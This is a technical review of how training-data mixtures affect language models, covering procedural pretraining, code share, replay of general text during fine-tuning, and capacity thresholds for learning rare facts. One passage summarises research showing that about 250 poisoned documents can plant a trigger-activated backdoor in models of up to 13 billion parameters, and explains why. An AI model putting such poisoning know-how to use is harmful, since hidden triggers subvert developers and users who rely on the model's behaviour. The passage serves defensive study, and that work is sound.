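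Evidence that the gains survive fine-tuning comes mainly from Jiang and colleagues, apparently from their 124-million-parameter models. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, perplexity was 32.3 with procedural data and 33.0 without. After fine-tuning on Python code, code-completion accuracy was 62.1% with procedural data and 60.5% without. They also report better results on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, though not on every task.

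The billion-parameter results don't show whether the benefit remains once a model has been trained into a finished assistant. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their models of up to seven billion parameters straight after pretraining, with at most a few examples in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning.

### Competing explanations

Only the parameters pass from the first stage to the second, so in one sense the benefit must come from better initial weights. Researchers disagree about what makes those weights better.

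The arrangement of the weights after the first training stage matters, not just their overall size, at least in the models Jiang and colleagues tested, most of which had only two layers. They shuffled the weights within each layer after that stage, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement. This removed the benefit on their diagnostic tasks, such as addition and looking up a value in a long list, except on sorting, where part of it remained. Adding random noise to the weights also reduced the benefit.

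Regularisation is a weaker explanation. Hu and colleagues had enough English text to avoid repeating any, so there was little memorisation for a regulariser to prevent. Jiang and colleagues tested a narrower version of the idea. In their experiments, the first stage left some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens, focused on just a few tokens. When they used a penalty to force the same focus in a model without a first stage, it did much worse than the model that had trained on procedural data. Regularisation could still play some part when a corpus is small enough that the model trains on it several times.

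Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the model reuses for English the attention heads it developed for brackets. They identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets, trained the model on English and then disabled the other half. The model did better with only the bracket heads than with a random half, though not as well as with all of them.

However, attention heads can't be the whole explanation for English. Jiang and colleagues kept only some of the layers from the first stage and reset the rest. Keeping the attention layers worked best for code without comments, but for English it was better to keep the MLP layers, which process each position separately. A model that kept only the MLP layers needed 42% of the web text to match the usual loss, compared with 55% for one that kept every layer.

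Researchers also disagree about what the reused parts do. Hu and colleagues argue that they help with grammar, while Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that they help the model retrieve information from far back in a text. Across 12 combinations of model size and corpus, shuffled brackets improved scores on the list test every time, and in seven cases by more than the variation between checkpoints. The grammar gain exceeded that variation in only one case. Patterns from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule, have no nesting, yet they raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points at three billion parameters, almost as much as brackets did. Riazhskykh and colleagues expected languages with more crossing grammatical links to benefit more from shuffled brackets, but found no stable relation.

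Retrieval looks like the better explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, copying improved the list test but raised the loss on ordinary English, so better retrieval is not enough to lower that loss.

The results for removing duplicates are also hard to explain. It was among the most useful tasks for Jiang and colleagues, but it lowered Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmark average by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task fails because a model can solve it without finding any particular earlier position, but that doesn't explain why it helped Jiang and colleagues' models. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens and computed the loss only on the answers, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion tokens and computed it on the random input lists as well. Much of Yamaguchi and colleagues'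 first stage may therefore have resembled the random-string control. The same could be true of copying, since the first half of each string is random.

### Code

Code is the most widely used addition to prose. It makes up 6.1%, 7.1% and 12% of the three mixed corpora that Yamaguchi and colleagues used. Developers include it mainly so that models can program, but many also hope it improves reasoning in ordinary language.

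Much of that hope comes from ablations, experiments that change one ingredient of the training and hold the rest fixed. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) is an ablation of code in pretraining. Jiang and colleagues cite it as evidence that code improves mathematics and the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. According to *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), it estimated that the best share of code for reasoning in natural language was 25%. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* itself puts the best share at 15–25%, but that estimate comes largely from comparing existing models, and models that differ in their share of code usually differ in other ways too.

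Fine-tuning experiments provide weaker support. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 14 base models before and after fine-tuning on code, prose or an equal mix of the two. A version trained on code or the mix came first on 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks, but on only 64% of the natural-language tasks. If the three fine-tuned versions were equally good, one of those two would come first about two thirds of the time.

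The effect of adding code depends on the task. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports on pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. In models with one billion parameters, scores on two tests of physical common sense fell steadily as the share of code rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. Scores on a test of social reasoning tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.51. One proposed reason for the fall in physical common sense is that code doesn't describe physical events. The correlations measure how consistent the trends were, but not how many points the models lost.

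The strongest challenge to the idea that code teaches reasoning is *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which describes models trained from scratch on a 10-trillion-token corpus. Pure code did not directly improve their reasoning. With the total number of tokens fixed, adding code weakened performance on tasks that depend on knowledge, especially mathematical reasoning. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have credited code with gains that came partly from documents combining code, explanations and mathematics. Similarly, in mid-training experiments by Liu and colleagues, code helped much less with school mathematics than mathematical text did.

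The share of code at which performance starts to fall differs between tasks. For natural-language tasks in general, the best estimates of that share are between 15% and 25%, while physical common sense gets worse between 25% and 45%. When the total amount of training data is fixed, though, even a small amount of code displaces some prose, and the loss depends on what the model would have learned from that prose.

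Code also contains nested brackets, so a corpus with plenty of code might make a first stage of training on brackets redundant. Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign of this at realistic shares of code. On the corpus with 12% code, the bracket stage still added 1.8 points at three billion parameters. The gain shrank to 0.2 points only when they removed all web text, leaving 82% code and 18% mathematics.

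## General web text mixed back into fine-tuning

Replay gives a language model more of what it has already learned, usually general web text mixed into fine-tuning, whereas brackets and code give it something new to learn. Developers have mostly used replay to protect old skills, but recent experiments show that it can also help with the new task, though usually when it makes up a much larger share of the training data.

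### Why a small training set causes two problems

A developer who fine-tunes on a few million tokens usually trains on each passage many times. At first, most of the loss comes from features that many passages share, such as vocabulary and layout, and learning these also lowers the loss on new text from the same domain. The remaining loss comes mostly from details specific to single passages, such as a name or a case number. The model can then lower the training loss further only by memorising these details, and its loss on new text starts to rise. Developers normally keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on new text.

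Forgetting begins earlier. Each training step moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the target loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. If g(target) and g(general) are the gradients of the loss on the two kinds of text and η is the step size, a step on target text changes the general loss by roughly

−η × g(target) · g(general)

If the gradients of the target loss and the general loss point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a small step that lowers the target loss also lowers the general loss. If they conflict, the step raises the general loss. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) describe transfer and forgetting in these terms in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. The target loss does not penalise steps that damage general skills, so the damage can build up.

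With a share r of general text in the mixture, the change becomes

−η × [(1 − r) × g(target) · g(general) + r × |g(general)|²]

The added term always pushes the general loss down. It is small just after pretraining, when that loss has little room to fall, and it grows as the model drifts from its pretrained state. This may be why a very small r can be enough.

A larger target set delays overfitting but makes forgetting worse, because the model trains for longer before it reaches the bottom of the U.

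### How much forgetting 1% of replay prevents

Bethune and colleagues measured both problems in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on web text. They then fine-tuned them on 12 domains, including arXiv papers, computer code, Enron emails, European Parliament proceedings and mathematics exercises. The target sets held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the replay share was 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5%. For each run they took the model at the bottom of the U and measured its loss on general web text. A single formula predicted that loss with an average error of about 0.5%:

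general loss after = general loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × r) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct target tokens, N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are positive constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting grows with D and shrinks with N. Replay has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the model's size by 1 + Br. For arXiv papers B is 544, so with 1% replay a model forgets about as much as one 6.4 times its size would without replay.

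For the smallest model (N = 41 million) and the largest arXiv set (D = 30 million), the fitted constants are A = 1,523, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Without replay, D^β is about 175 and N^α about 430,000, so A × D^β / N^α is 1,523 × 175 / 430,000 = 0.62. Adding E, the general loss rises by 0.68. With 1% replay, the 0.62 is divided by 6.44^0.74, or about 4, which reduces it to 0.16 and the total rise to 0.22.

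The table gives the results of the same calculation for two other domains. They are approximate, because the published exponents have only two decimals.

| Target domain | Rise in general loss, no replay | With 1% replay | With 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| arXiv papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Replay helps most with the mathematics exercises, which differ greatly from web text, and least with Wikipedia, which resembles it.

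By this formula, Bethune and colleagues' conclusion that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting is too strong for the smallest model on arXiv papers, where about a third of the rise remains. It is fairer for the largest model. That model's general loss rises by 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with 1%, but nearly all of the 0.07 is the constant E, which has little to do with the target text. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit even if the model sees only general text.

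The share of replayed text hardly changed the loss on the target domain, and with 900,000 tokens of Enron emails, a little replay lowered it. In one run with 1% replay, the model needed only about 600,000 tokens of general text to reach the bottom of the U. But those tokens have to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues gave the smallest model a large target set and only a tiny pool of general text, it saw the same general text so often that it overfitted to that as well, and its general loss rose.

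### When replay improves the target task

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that replay can improve performance on the target task, even though it moves the training data further from that task. They measured only the loss on new target text and did not measure forgetting. They tried replay shares from 25% to 87.5%, far above the 5% maximum that Bethune and colleagues tried.

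Most of their models had 150 million parameters and trained on 4 billion total tokens, with only 4 million distinct tokens of target data. The target data was mathematical web text (FineMath), code (StarCoder) or instructions with answers (Flan). The general text came from C4, a web corpus filtered to exclude code. When they lengthened fine-tuning to fit in replay, they shortened pretraining by the same amount to keep total computation equal. They tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the target data for the version without replay.

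The reported gains are in data efficiency. A gain of 1.87 means that training without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Replay and some target data earlier, in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

The mid-training columns use a stronger baseline, in which the target data come at the end of one continuous run. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the learning rate again and resets the optimiser, the algorithm that computes the updates. Before any replay, avoiding that restart and using a better learning-rate schedule improved data efficiency by 2.77 times for Flan, 6.37 times for FineMath and 9.92 times for StarCoder. The schedule therefore mattered more than replay in all three domains.

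Developers who fine-tune someone else's model can't change how its pretraining ended, but they can still replay general data during fine-tuning. Kotha and Liang tried this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version on web-navigation demonstrations and got 32.86% accuracy without replay. Mixing in general instruction-following conversations improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, more than mixing in demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. They also trained the base model on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up about 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Replaying general text improved the model's accuracy on a Basque test of commonsense reasoning by up to 2%. In both experiments they replayed public substitutes because they did not have Llama's own training data.

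Kotha and Liang offer two hypotheses about why replay helps. The first concerns the start of fine-tuning, when the loss jumps for a few steps before falling below its earlier level. Replay makes the change in data less abrupt, and the longer training stage leaves more time to recover. They say more experiments are needed to determine whether the jump does lasting harm.

Their other hypothesis is overfitting, which they illustrate with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. They train the regression first on many "pretraining" points, then on a few noisy points that follow a slightly different rule. With fewer than 400 new points, the model fits their noise and can do worse than guessing. Mixing in old points reduces the error, because the old rule is nearly right and the extra data average out the noise. As in the image experiments, mixing adds a little bias but reduces variance.

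Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, though. In the regression, a well-chosen penalty on large parameters worked much better than replay. The nearest equivalent for language models is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, but it worked less well than replay.

Replay helped most when the model had little earlier training on the target data. It was critical for code when all the code came in the last stage, but when 75% of the code had already appeared in the first stage, it no longer helped and sometimes hurt. However, how rare the data was doesn't explain the differences between domains. C4 excludes code and contains plenty of text that resembles Flan, yet Flan gained the most from replay and code the least.

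### Repeating scarce target text among general text

General text has a similar effect in pretraining, where mixing in English allowed many more passes over a scarce German text. Sedova and colleagues built this into a formula. Let T be the total number of training tokens, U the number of distinct target tokens and r the share of general text. The number of passes over the target text is then

k = (1 − r) × T / U

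and the amount of useful data is

useful data = r × T + τ × U × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(k − 1)/c))]

The constant τ is the value of a target token relative to a general one, and c sets how quickly repeated tokens lose their value. If c were 10, for instance, four passes would be worth about 3.6 passes over fresh text, 20 passes would be worth 9.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. The general text in the first term is always fresh, so its value keeps growing. The predicted loss on the target is

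target loss = L₀ + A / (useful data)^α + γ × (1 − r)

where L₀, A, α and γ are fitted constants. The last term is a penalty that grows with the target's share of the mixture.

The number of passes over the German corpus determined when overfitting began. A target share of 20% could be harmless with a large corpus but harmful with a small one, which would be repeated more often. Larger models overfitted after fewer passes, but they still reached a lower loss than smaller ones before overfitting.

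The formula is useful but imprecise. Sedova and colleagues measured how much training a developer would waste by using the formula's mixture instead of the best one they found. The median waste was 26% of the training tokens, compared with 88% for a formula that counts repeated tokens as new.

They also found that broadening the target dataset may work better than repeating it. In one experiment, the target was the web text that scored highest on an automatic quality measure. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 when the target set was the top 1% of documents and 2.33 when it was roughly the top 10%, even though the added documents scored lower.

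### Showing the target data earlier

A developer who controls pretraining can also spread some target data through it, which makes the target data the rare, out-of-domain part of the mixture.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of them from a target set, and then fine-tuned them on the same set. The target sets were symbolic music, chemistry texts and mathematical proofs, with about 300 million tokens each. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the best mixtures lowered the final target loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. The gain for proofs, though small, was enough to beat a model with 3 billion parameters trained on the proofs only during fine-tuning.

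Replay shares of 10% and 20% slowed overfitting on the music data, but a model with 10% replay still did clearly worse than one with early exposure to music and no replay. When the music set was very small (3 million or 30 million tokens) and pretraining was long, however, even a 0.1% share of music in pretraining meant so many repetitions that the model could end up worse than with fine-tuning alone. With 30 million tokens, it was better to wait until the last tenth of pretraining to mix in music.

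Early exposure may also have a benefit that shows up only later. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026), models were pretrained on web text, post-trained on a target such as music, and then fine-tuned further on an unrelated subject such as chemistry. The last stage simulates a customer adapting a released model. Most of the models had 135 million parameters, and the main results also held at one billion.

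Right after post-training, models pretrained with the music data had almost the same music loss as models pretrained without it, so a developer who tested only at that point would have seen no reason to prefer them. After the chemistry stage, the models pretrained with music data had a lower music loss, and the more of that data their pretraining had included, the lower the loss was.

Those models had also seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with exactly one pass over the music data, divided between pretraining and post-training. Keeping all of it for post-training gave the lowest loss right after that stage, but moving some of it into pretraining gave a lower loss after the chemistry stage. They conclude that it is best to put some of the music data in each of the first two stages.

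The proposed explanation uses a small linear network in which a skill consists of features of varying strength. Some features serve several tasks and others only the target. A target-only feature with zero strength at the start of post-training stays at zero, so post-training can fit the target only by altering shared features, which later fine-tuning overwrites. If a fraction *a* of the pretraining data is target data, a target-only feature of strength *b* has an effective strength of *ab*. When *ab* is large enough, the network learns the feature during pretraining. Later fine-tuning on another subject does not change that feature, because the new data never activate it.

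Features in real language models are rarely exactly zero, so this is an idealised case. Feng and colleagues also gave models at most one pass over the target data during pretraining, and they tested only ordinary fine-tuning as the last stage. Adding 1% replay during post-training further protected the target skill in the small models. At one billion parameters this protection was weaker, but replay still helped preserve general performance.

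### What replay costs

If the number of steps on target data stays the same, a replay share r multiplies the total number of training steps by 1/(1 − r). At 1% the increase is negligible. A share of 50% doubles the training, and 87.5% makes it eight times as long. That may be acceptable for a small fine-tuning set, but it takes a lot of compute in continued pretraining, where the new data can run to billions of tokens.

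Abbes and colleagues compared using extra computation for replay with using it for a larger model. They trained models with 99 million to 6 billion parameters on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens of each. Adding 25% replay was a better use of computation than a larger model, but increasing replay from 25% to 50% was not.

If the total amount of training is fixed and target text is plentiful, each replayed token takes the place of a target token that might have taught the model something new. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), raising the replay share from 0% to 50% during continued training on medical text reduced forgetting but steadily weakened the model's medical performance. Kotha and Liang got a seemingly contradictory result in a setting where replay displaced no target data, because they had only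 4 million target tokens and took the training time for replay from pretraining.

One way to reduce the downside is to replay only what the model is forgetting. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each general passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began, and each target passage by how much the model could still learn from it. The model then trains on the passages with the highest scores from both groups. The share of replayed text starts at zero and reaches 19% to 32% by the end. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, its general loss rose by 0.071, compared with 0.125 for a fixed 10% share of replay that gave the same performance on legal text. The method needs extra computation to score the passages, and a second model already trained on the target data.

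### Forgetting that the loss does not show

Bethune and colleagues used the loss on general web text as a stand-in for general ability, but an average loss can hide large differences between subjects. When Thede and colleagues trained a model on German without replay, it forgot some kinds of web knowledge far more than it forgot mathematics textbooks. Fixed replay reduced forgetting of every kind, but the model still forgot the same kinds of knowledge most.

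Replay can also prevent much more of the rise in loss than of the decline in skills. Thede and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on German text. Without replay, its general loss rose by 0.419 and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests of general ability fell by 10.8 points. With 32% replay, the loss rose by only 0.019, but accuracy still fell by 3.9 points. Replay therefore prevented about 95% of the rise in loss but only 64% of the fall in accuracy. Qwen's pretraining data are not public, so the replayed text came from another developer's corpus, and the loss on that corpus may be a poor measure of what Qwen had learned.

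A model can lose skills that barely appear in web text. Assistants learn in post-training to follow instructions, reason through problems and write answers of a suitable length. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes fine-tuning such assistants on new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered their scores by at least 28 points on average on each test that required a written answer, and at least halved the typical length of their responses. Replaying assistant turns, the parts of a conversation that the model writes, kept the average drop on every general test within 3 points. Developers also mix harmless examples into fine-tuning data to suppress harmful behaviour. Loss on web text would be a poor check on whether that had worked, just as it would be for whether an assistant had kept its skills.

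## Rare facts in a web corpus: when a small share is never learned

A model may recall almost none of a large collection of facts, even when the collection makes up a fifth of the training data and the model has trained on every item thousands of times. The coverage argument for adding rare data can therefore fail for such collections, because it assumes that a model learns at least a little from everything the developer adds.

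### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented hundreds of thousands of people and mixed their biographies into educational web pages. Each biography gave a date and city of birth, a university, a subject and an employer, all chosen at random, so a model could know them only by memorising them. The order and wording of a biography's sentences changed each time it appeared in training. To test recall, Gu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match.

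The table gives the results for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture.

| Share of biographies (r) | Appearances of each biography (approx.) | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 15% | 150 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

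These are averages of three runs, with a standard deviation of about three points at the higher shares. Gu and colleagues use the term "critical mixing ratio" for the share at which recall starts to rise sharply, which here is between 25% and 30%. The model could store most of the biographies, since it recalled 58% of the facts at the highest share.

A smaller share also means fewer appearances, but at a 20% share, longer training did not make up the difference. Gu and colleagues trained the model 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and recall stayed near zero. At a 40% share, about 400 appearances had been enough for 40% recall. As they lowered the share from 80% to 40%, the training needed to reach a given level of recall grew in inverse proportion to the share. Below 40% it grew much faster. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as much training as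 predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares.

A model with 410 million parameters, trained on a mix that included 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing from them when they made up 30% or less of the mix and about 80% when they made up 40%. With the share fixed, recall jumped in the same way once models reached a critical size. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a critical share, but they trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, respectively. Those runs were far too short to fill the models' capacity, so their recall may have been low because the biographies appeared too few times, rather than because the models lacked capacity.

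The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump is not an artefact of requiring exact answers. It also occurs when models learn a procedure. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Models learned that calculation only when the share of examples or the model's size exceeded a critical value.

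### How limited capacity produces a threshold

The proposed explanation treats training as a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited size. A model can store only so much information about its training data. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the limit was about two bits per parameter. Their theory assumes that a thoroughly trained model uses this capacity in the way that minimizes total loss.

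If all the facts in a collection are equally common, every bit spent on them lowers the loss on the collection by the same amount, p, until the model has stored them all. The more facts there are, the smaller p is. Web text is different. The first bits capture very common patterns and save a lot, and later bits save less and less. If the part of the web loss that a model can reduce is A/M^α, where M is the capacity spent on web text and A and α are constants, one more bit lowers the total loss by

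- r × p if it stores a fact
- (1 − r) × A × α / M^(1 + α) if it stores something about web text

The model learns no facts as long as the web text still offers the larger saving when it occupies the whole capacity.

Suppose A is 100, α is 1, and the collection has 20 equally common facts of one bit each, so p is 0.05. A model with a capacity of 100 bits trains on a mixture with 10% facts. Storing one fact lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but taking the bit it needs from the web text raises it by about 0.9 × 100/100² = 0.009. The best allocation therefore includes no facts, although 20 bits would hold all of them. The table shows what happens at other shares and in a model with twice the capacity.

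| Share of facts (r) | Facts learned with 100 bits | Facts learned with 200 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 20 |
| 15% | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 11 | 20 |
| 25% | 20 | 20 |

Longer training doesn't help the smaller model at 10%, because the shortage is of capacity, not of examples.

When r is small, the critical ratio follows a power law:

critical r ∝ 1 / (p × M^(1 + α))

The frequency of a single fact in the whole corpus is r × p, so the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M^(1 + α). The exponent is greater than one, so doubling a model's size more than halves this minimum.

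To test this, Gu and colleagues made some biographies much more common than others in a set of 10,000 that took up only 1% of the corpus. The threshold frequency fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 that the theory predicted from how loss on web text fell as models grew. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. The models did learn the more common biographies, so a model can learn facts from a source with a 1% share if each fact appears often enough.

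### Forgetting between appearances

The knapsack theory describes where training ends but not how it gets there. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives an account of the steps. When a small model trains on a rare task, its parameters move towards a solution, but updates from common text undo the change before the task comes up again. A larger model has already learned the common patterns well enough that they produce only weak updates, so more of what it learns from the rare task survives. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the features that survive are those with the highest product of frequency and usefulness, which is much the same ranking as in the knapsack theory.

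They tested this by adding two artificial tasks to the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. Showing 100 examples together every 100 batches also left a higher loss than showing one example in every batch, although the total was the same. A fixed capacity limit alone would not predict that difference.

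Real facts follow a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. Gu and colleagues tested three families of open models on 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training data. The popularity a fact needed for reliable recall generally fell as models got larger, at different rates in different families. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also describes a pattern in which, as models get smaller, rarer topics drop below the threshold for recall first. Its data come from existing models, so it can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other differences between topics.

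Training loss can fall even when a model fails to learn rare facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models continued training on documents with updated facts. They learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned people and places, and no model ever learned about some of them. In one long run with a one-billion-parameter model, perplexity on the new documents kept falling and then levelled off, but recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

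Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in mixed sources such as Wikipedia, where simple facts and scientific theories may have different thresholds. Performance would then improve gradually with the share of added data, even though many individual facts remained below their thresholds.

### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

Raising the added source's share of the training data can get it past the threshold, but leaves less room for other text. When biographies from the full set of 1.28 million made up 30% of the 410-million-parameter model's training data, the model still recalled almost none of them, and its accuracy on general tasks fell by about two points.

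Gu and colleagues instead discarded some of the biographies at random and showed the rest more often. In the worked example with 20 facts and a 10% share, the 100-bit model learned none of the facts. If the developer keeps only nine facts, each one saves 0.1/9 = 0.011, more than the saving from web text, and the model learns all nine. With 12 facts, each one saves 0.008, and the model again learns none.

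The experiment showed the same sudden change. Accuracy was 23.5%, 37.5% and 39.8% when the model was trained with 25%, 50% and 56.25% of the biographies, but it dropped back to near zero with 62.5%. General performance fell by no more than two points, the limit that Gu and colleagues had set. The remedy is awkward for a developer who wants coverage because it requires leaving out part of the collection.

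The other remedy keeps all the facts but shortens some of the text. Gu and colleagues collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and added compact entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. Biographical text stayed at 10% of the total, so each fact appeared more often without displacing any more of the general text.

They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on this mixture. Compact entries amounting to 10% of the original biographical text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, the frequency tripled and the model learned 20 times as many. Discarding half the biographies, without adding compact entries, also quadrupled the number of facts learned. All these multiples start from a very low number, but they still suggest that a developer close to the threshold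 can gain far more from rewriting the added data than from adding more of it.

### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

A result from security research seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to teach models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters a simple behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. The number needed stayed roughly constant even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

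The two results conflict less when both are expressed as a number of appearances. Souly and colleagues increased the corpus in proportion to the model, as developers commonly do. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency a fact needs to be learned falls slightly faster than the model grows. In a corpus that grows with the model, the number of appearances needed should therefore fall slowly, by a little over a third between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Such a small change would be hard to detect in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents.

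This can't be the whole answer, because the number of documents still mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues changed the size of the corpus but not of the model. The result probably also depends on what the model has to learn. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million facts, and each improves the prediction of only a few tokens. The triggered behaviour is a single rule that takes up little capacity and improves the prediction of long stretches of text. In knapsack terms, it is a small item of high value, so it can be worth storing even at a tiny share. The model then has to see it often enough to learn it, which depends on the number of examples. A model can learn a single surprising text in even fewer training steps.

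The tasks that Huang and colleagues added suggest the same thing. When they measured what models of different sizes had learned, they included the clock-like addition about 3,000 times as often as the simple comparison.

Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research, notes that 100 documents were too few in every model. It leaves open whether the constant number holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened one such triggered behaviour, as expected if models forget rare data between appearances.

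### The best share for each of five domains

A source above its threshold can still take up too much of a mixture. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) looked for the best share of each of five kinds of logic problem in mid-training: ciphers, invented arithmetic operations, formal logic, constraint puzzles and questions about counterfactual worlds. They trained an open 8-billion-parameter model on 30 mixtures, each with five random seeds and about 1.5 billion tokens.

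For all five kinds, average accuracy was highest when the kind made up between 10% and 40% of the problem mixture. Curves fitted to the results peaked at 9.9% for ciphers, 15.0% for logic, 15.9% for operations, 26.0% for counterfactual questions and 35.1% for puzzles. These shares add up to 102%, so no mixture can have all five kinds at their peaks. Raising one share also lowers the others, and the design can't separate the two effects. Xu and Zheng therefore describe the peaks as averages over the mixtures they tried, not as a recommended mixture.

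After mid-training on a mixture of logic problems that was 72% ciphers and had no counterfactual questions, accuracy on counterfactual questions fell from 83.6% to 45.6%. Much of this fall looks like ordinary forgetting that any new training data might have caused, because mid-training on general web text instead of the logic problems reduced accuracy even further, to 29.2%.

Xu and Zheng then tested whether later fine-tuning on worked problems could repair an unbalanced mixture. They call this fine-tuning alignment, though it had nothing to do with safety. For each of 24 models, they gave more of a fixed fine-tuning budget to the kinds of problem the model was weaker at. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on average, but none of the 240 gaps between two kinds of problem in the same model shrank by five points or more. Dividing the budget equally among all kinds gave almost the same result. Concentrating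 it further on the weaker kinds closed some gaps but cut the average gain by about half.

The result of zero out of 240 is less conclusive than it sounds. The rule for dividing up the budget could narrow a gap by at most about seven points, so five points was close to the maximum. Some kinds of problem are also harder than others. Before any of this training, the model answered 83.6% of the counterfactual questions correctly and 3.6% of the puzzles.

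Xu and Zheng's own comparison of full training pipelines suggests the opposite. After mid-training, the model with 72% ciphers scored 36.6% overall, and one with equal shares scored 56.3%. After the same round of fine-tuning, both scored 64.8%. The smaller gaps had remained after a short, weak round of later training, but this fine-tuning was more effective. A third mixture, chosen from the fitted curves, scored 3.6 points higher than the balanced one after reinforcement learning, but the difference was only marginally significant.

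### Why small experiments choose the wrong share

Developers usually test mixtures on small models or short runs before training a large model. The threshold makes this risky for rare sources. In the worked example, a developer who tested only the 100-bit model at a 10% share might conclude that adding the facts is useless, even though the 200-bit model learns all of them at the same share.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, built the capacity argument into a formula for choosing mixtures. They fitted it to models with up to 7 billion parameters, then used it to choose the mixture for a model with 55 billion. All of these models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. As models grew, the best share of knowledge-rich text rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell. The large model scored 53.2% on a weighted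 average of seven tests with the formula's mixture, a modest gain over the 51.4% it scored with a mixture tuned on small models and used unchanged. With a mixture designed by hand, it scored 49.6%.

A shorter trial run can be misleading even if the model stays the same size. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text to find the mixture with the lowest loss on new Wikipedia text. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% Wikipedia, or about five passes over the articles. In a trial run one sixteenth as long, the best mixture was 100% Wikipedia, which took two passes over the articles but would have taken 32 in the full run.

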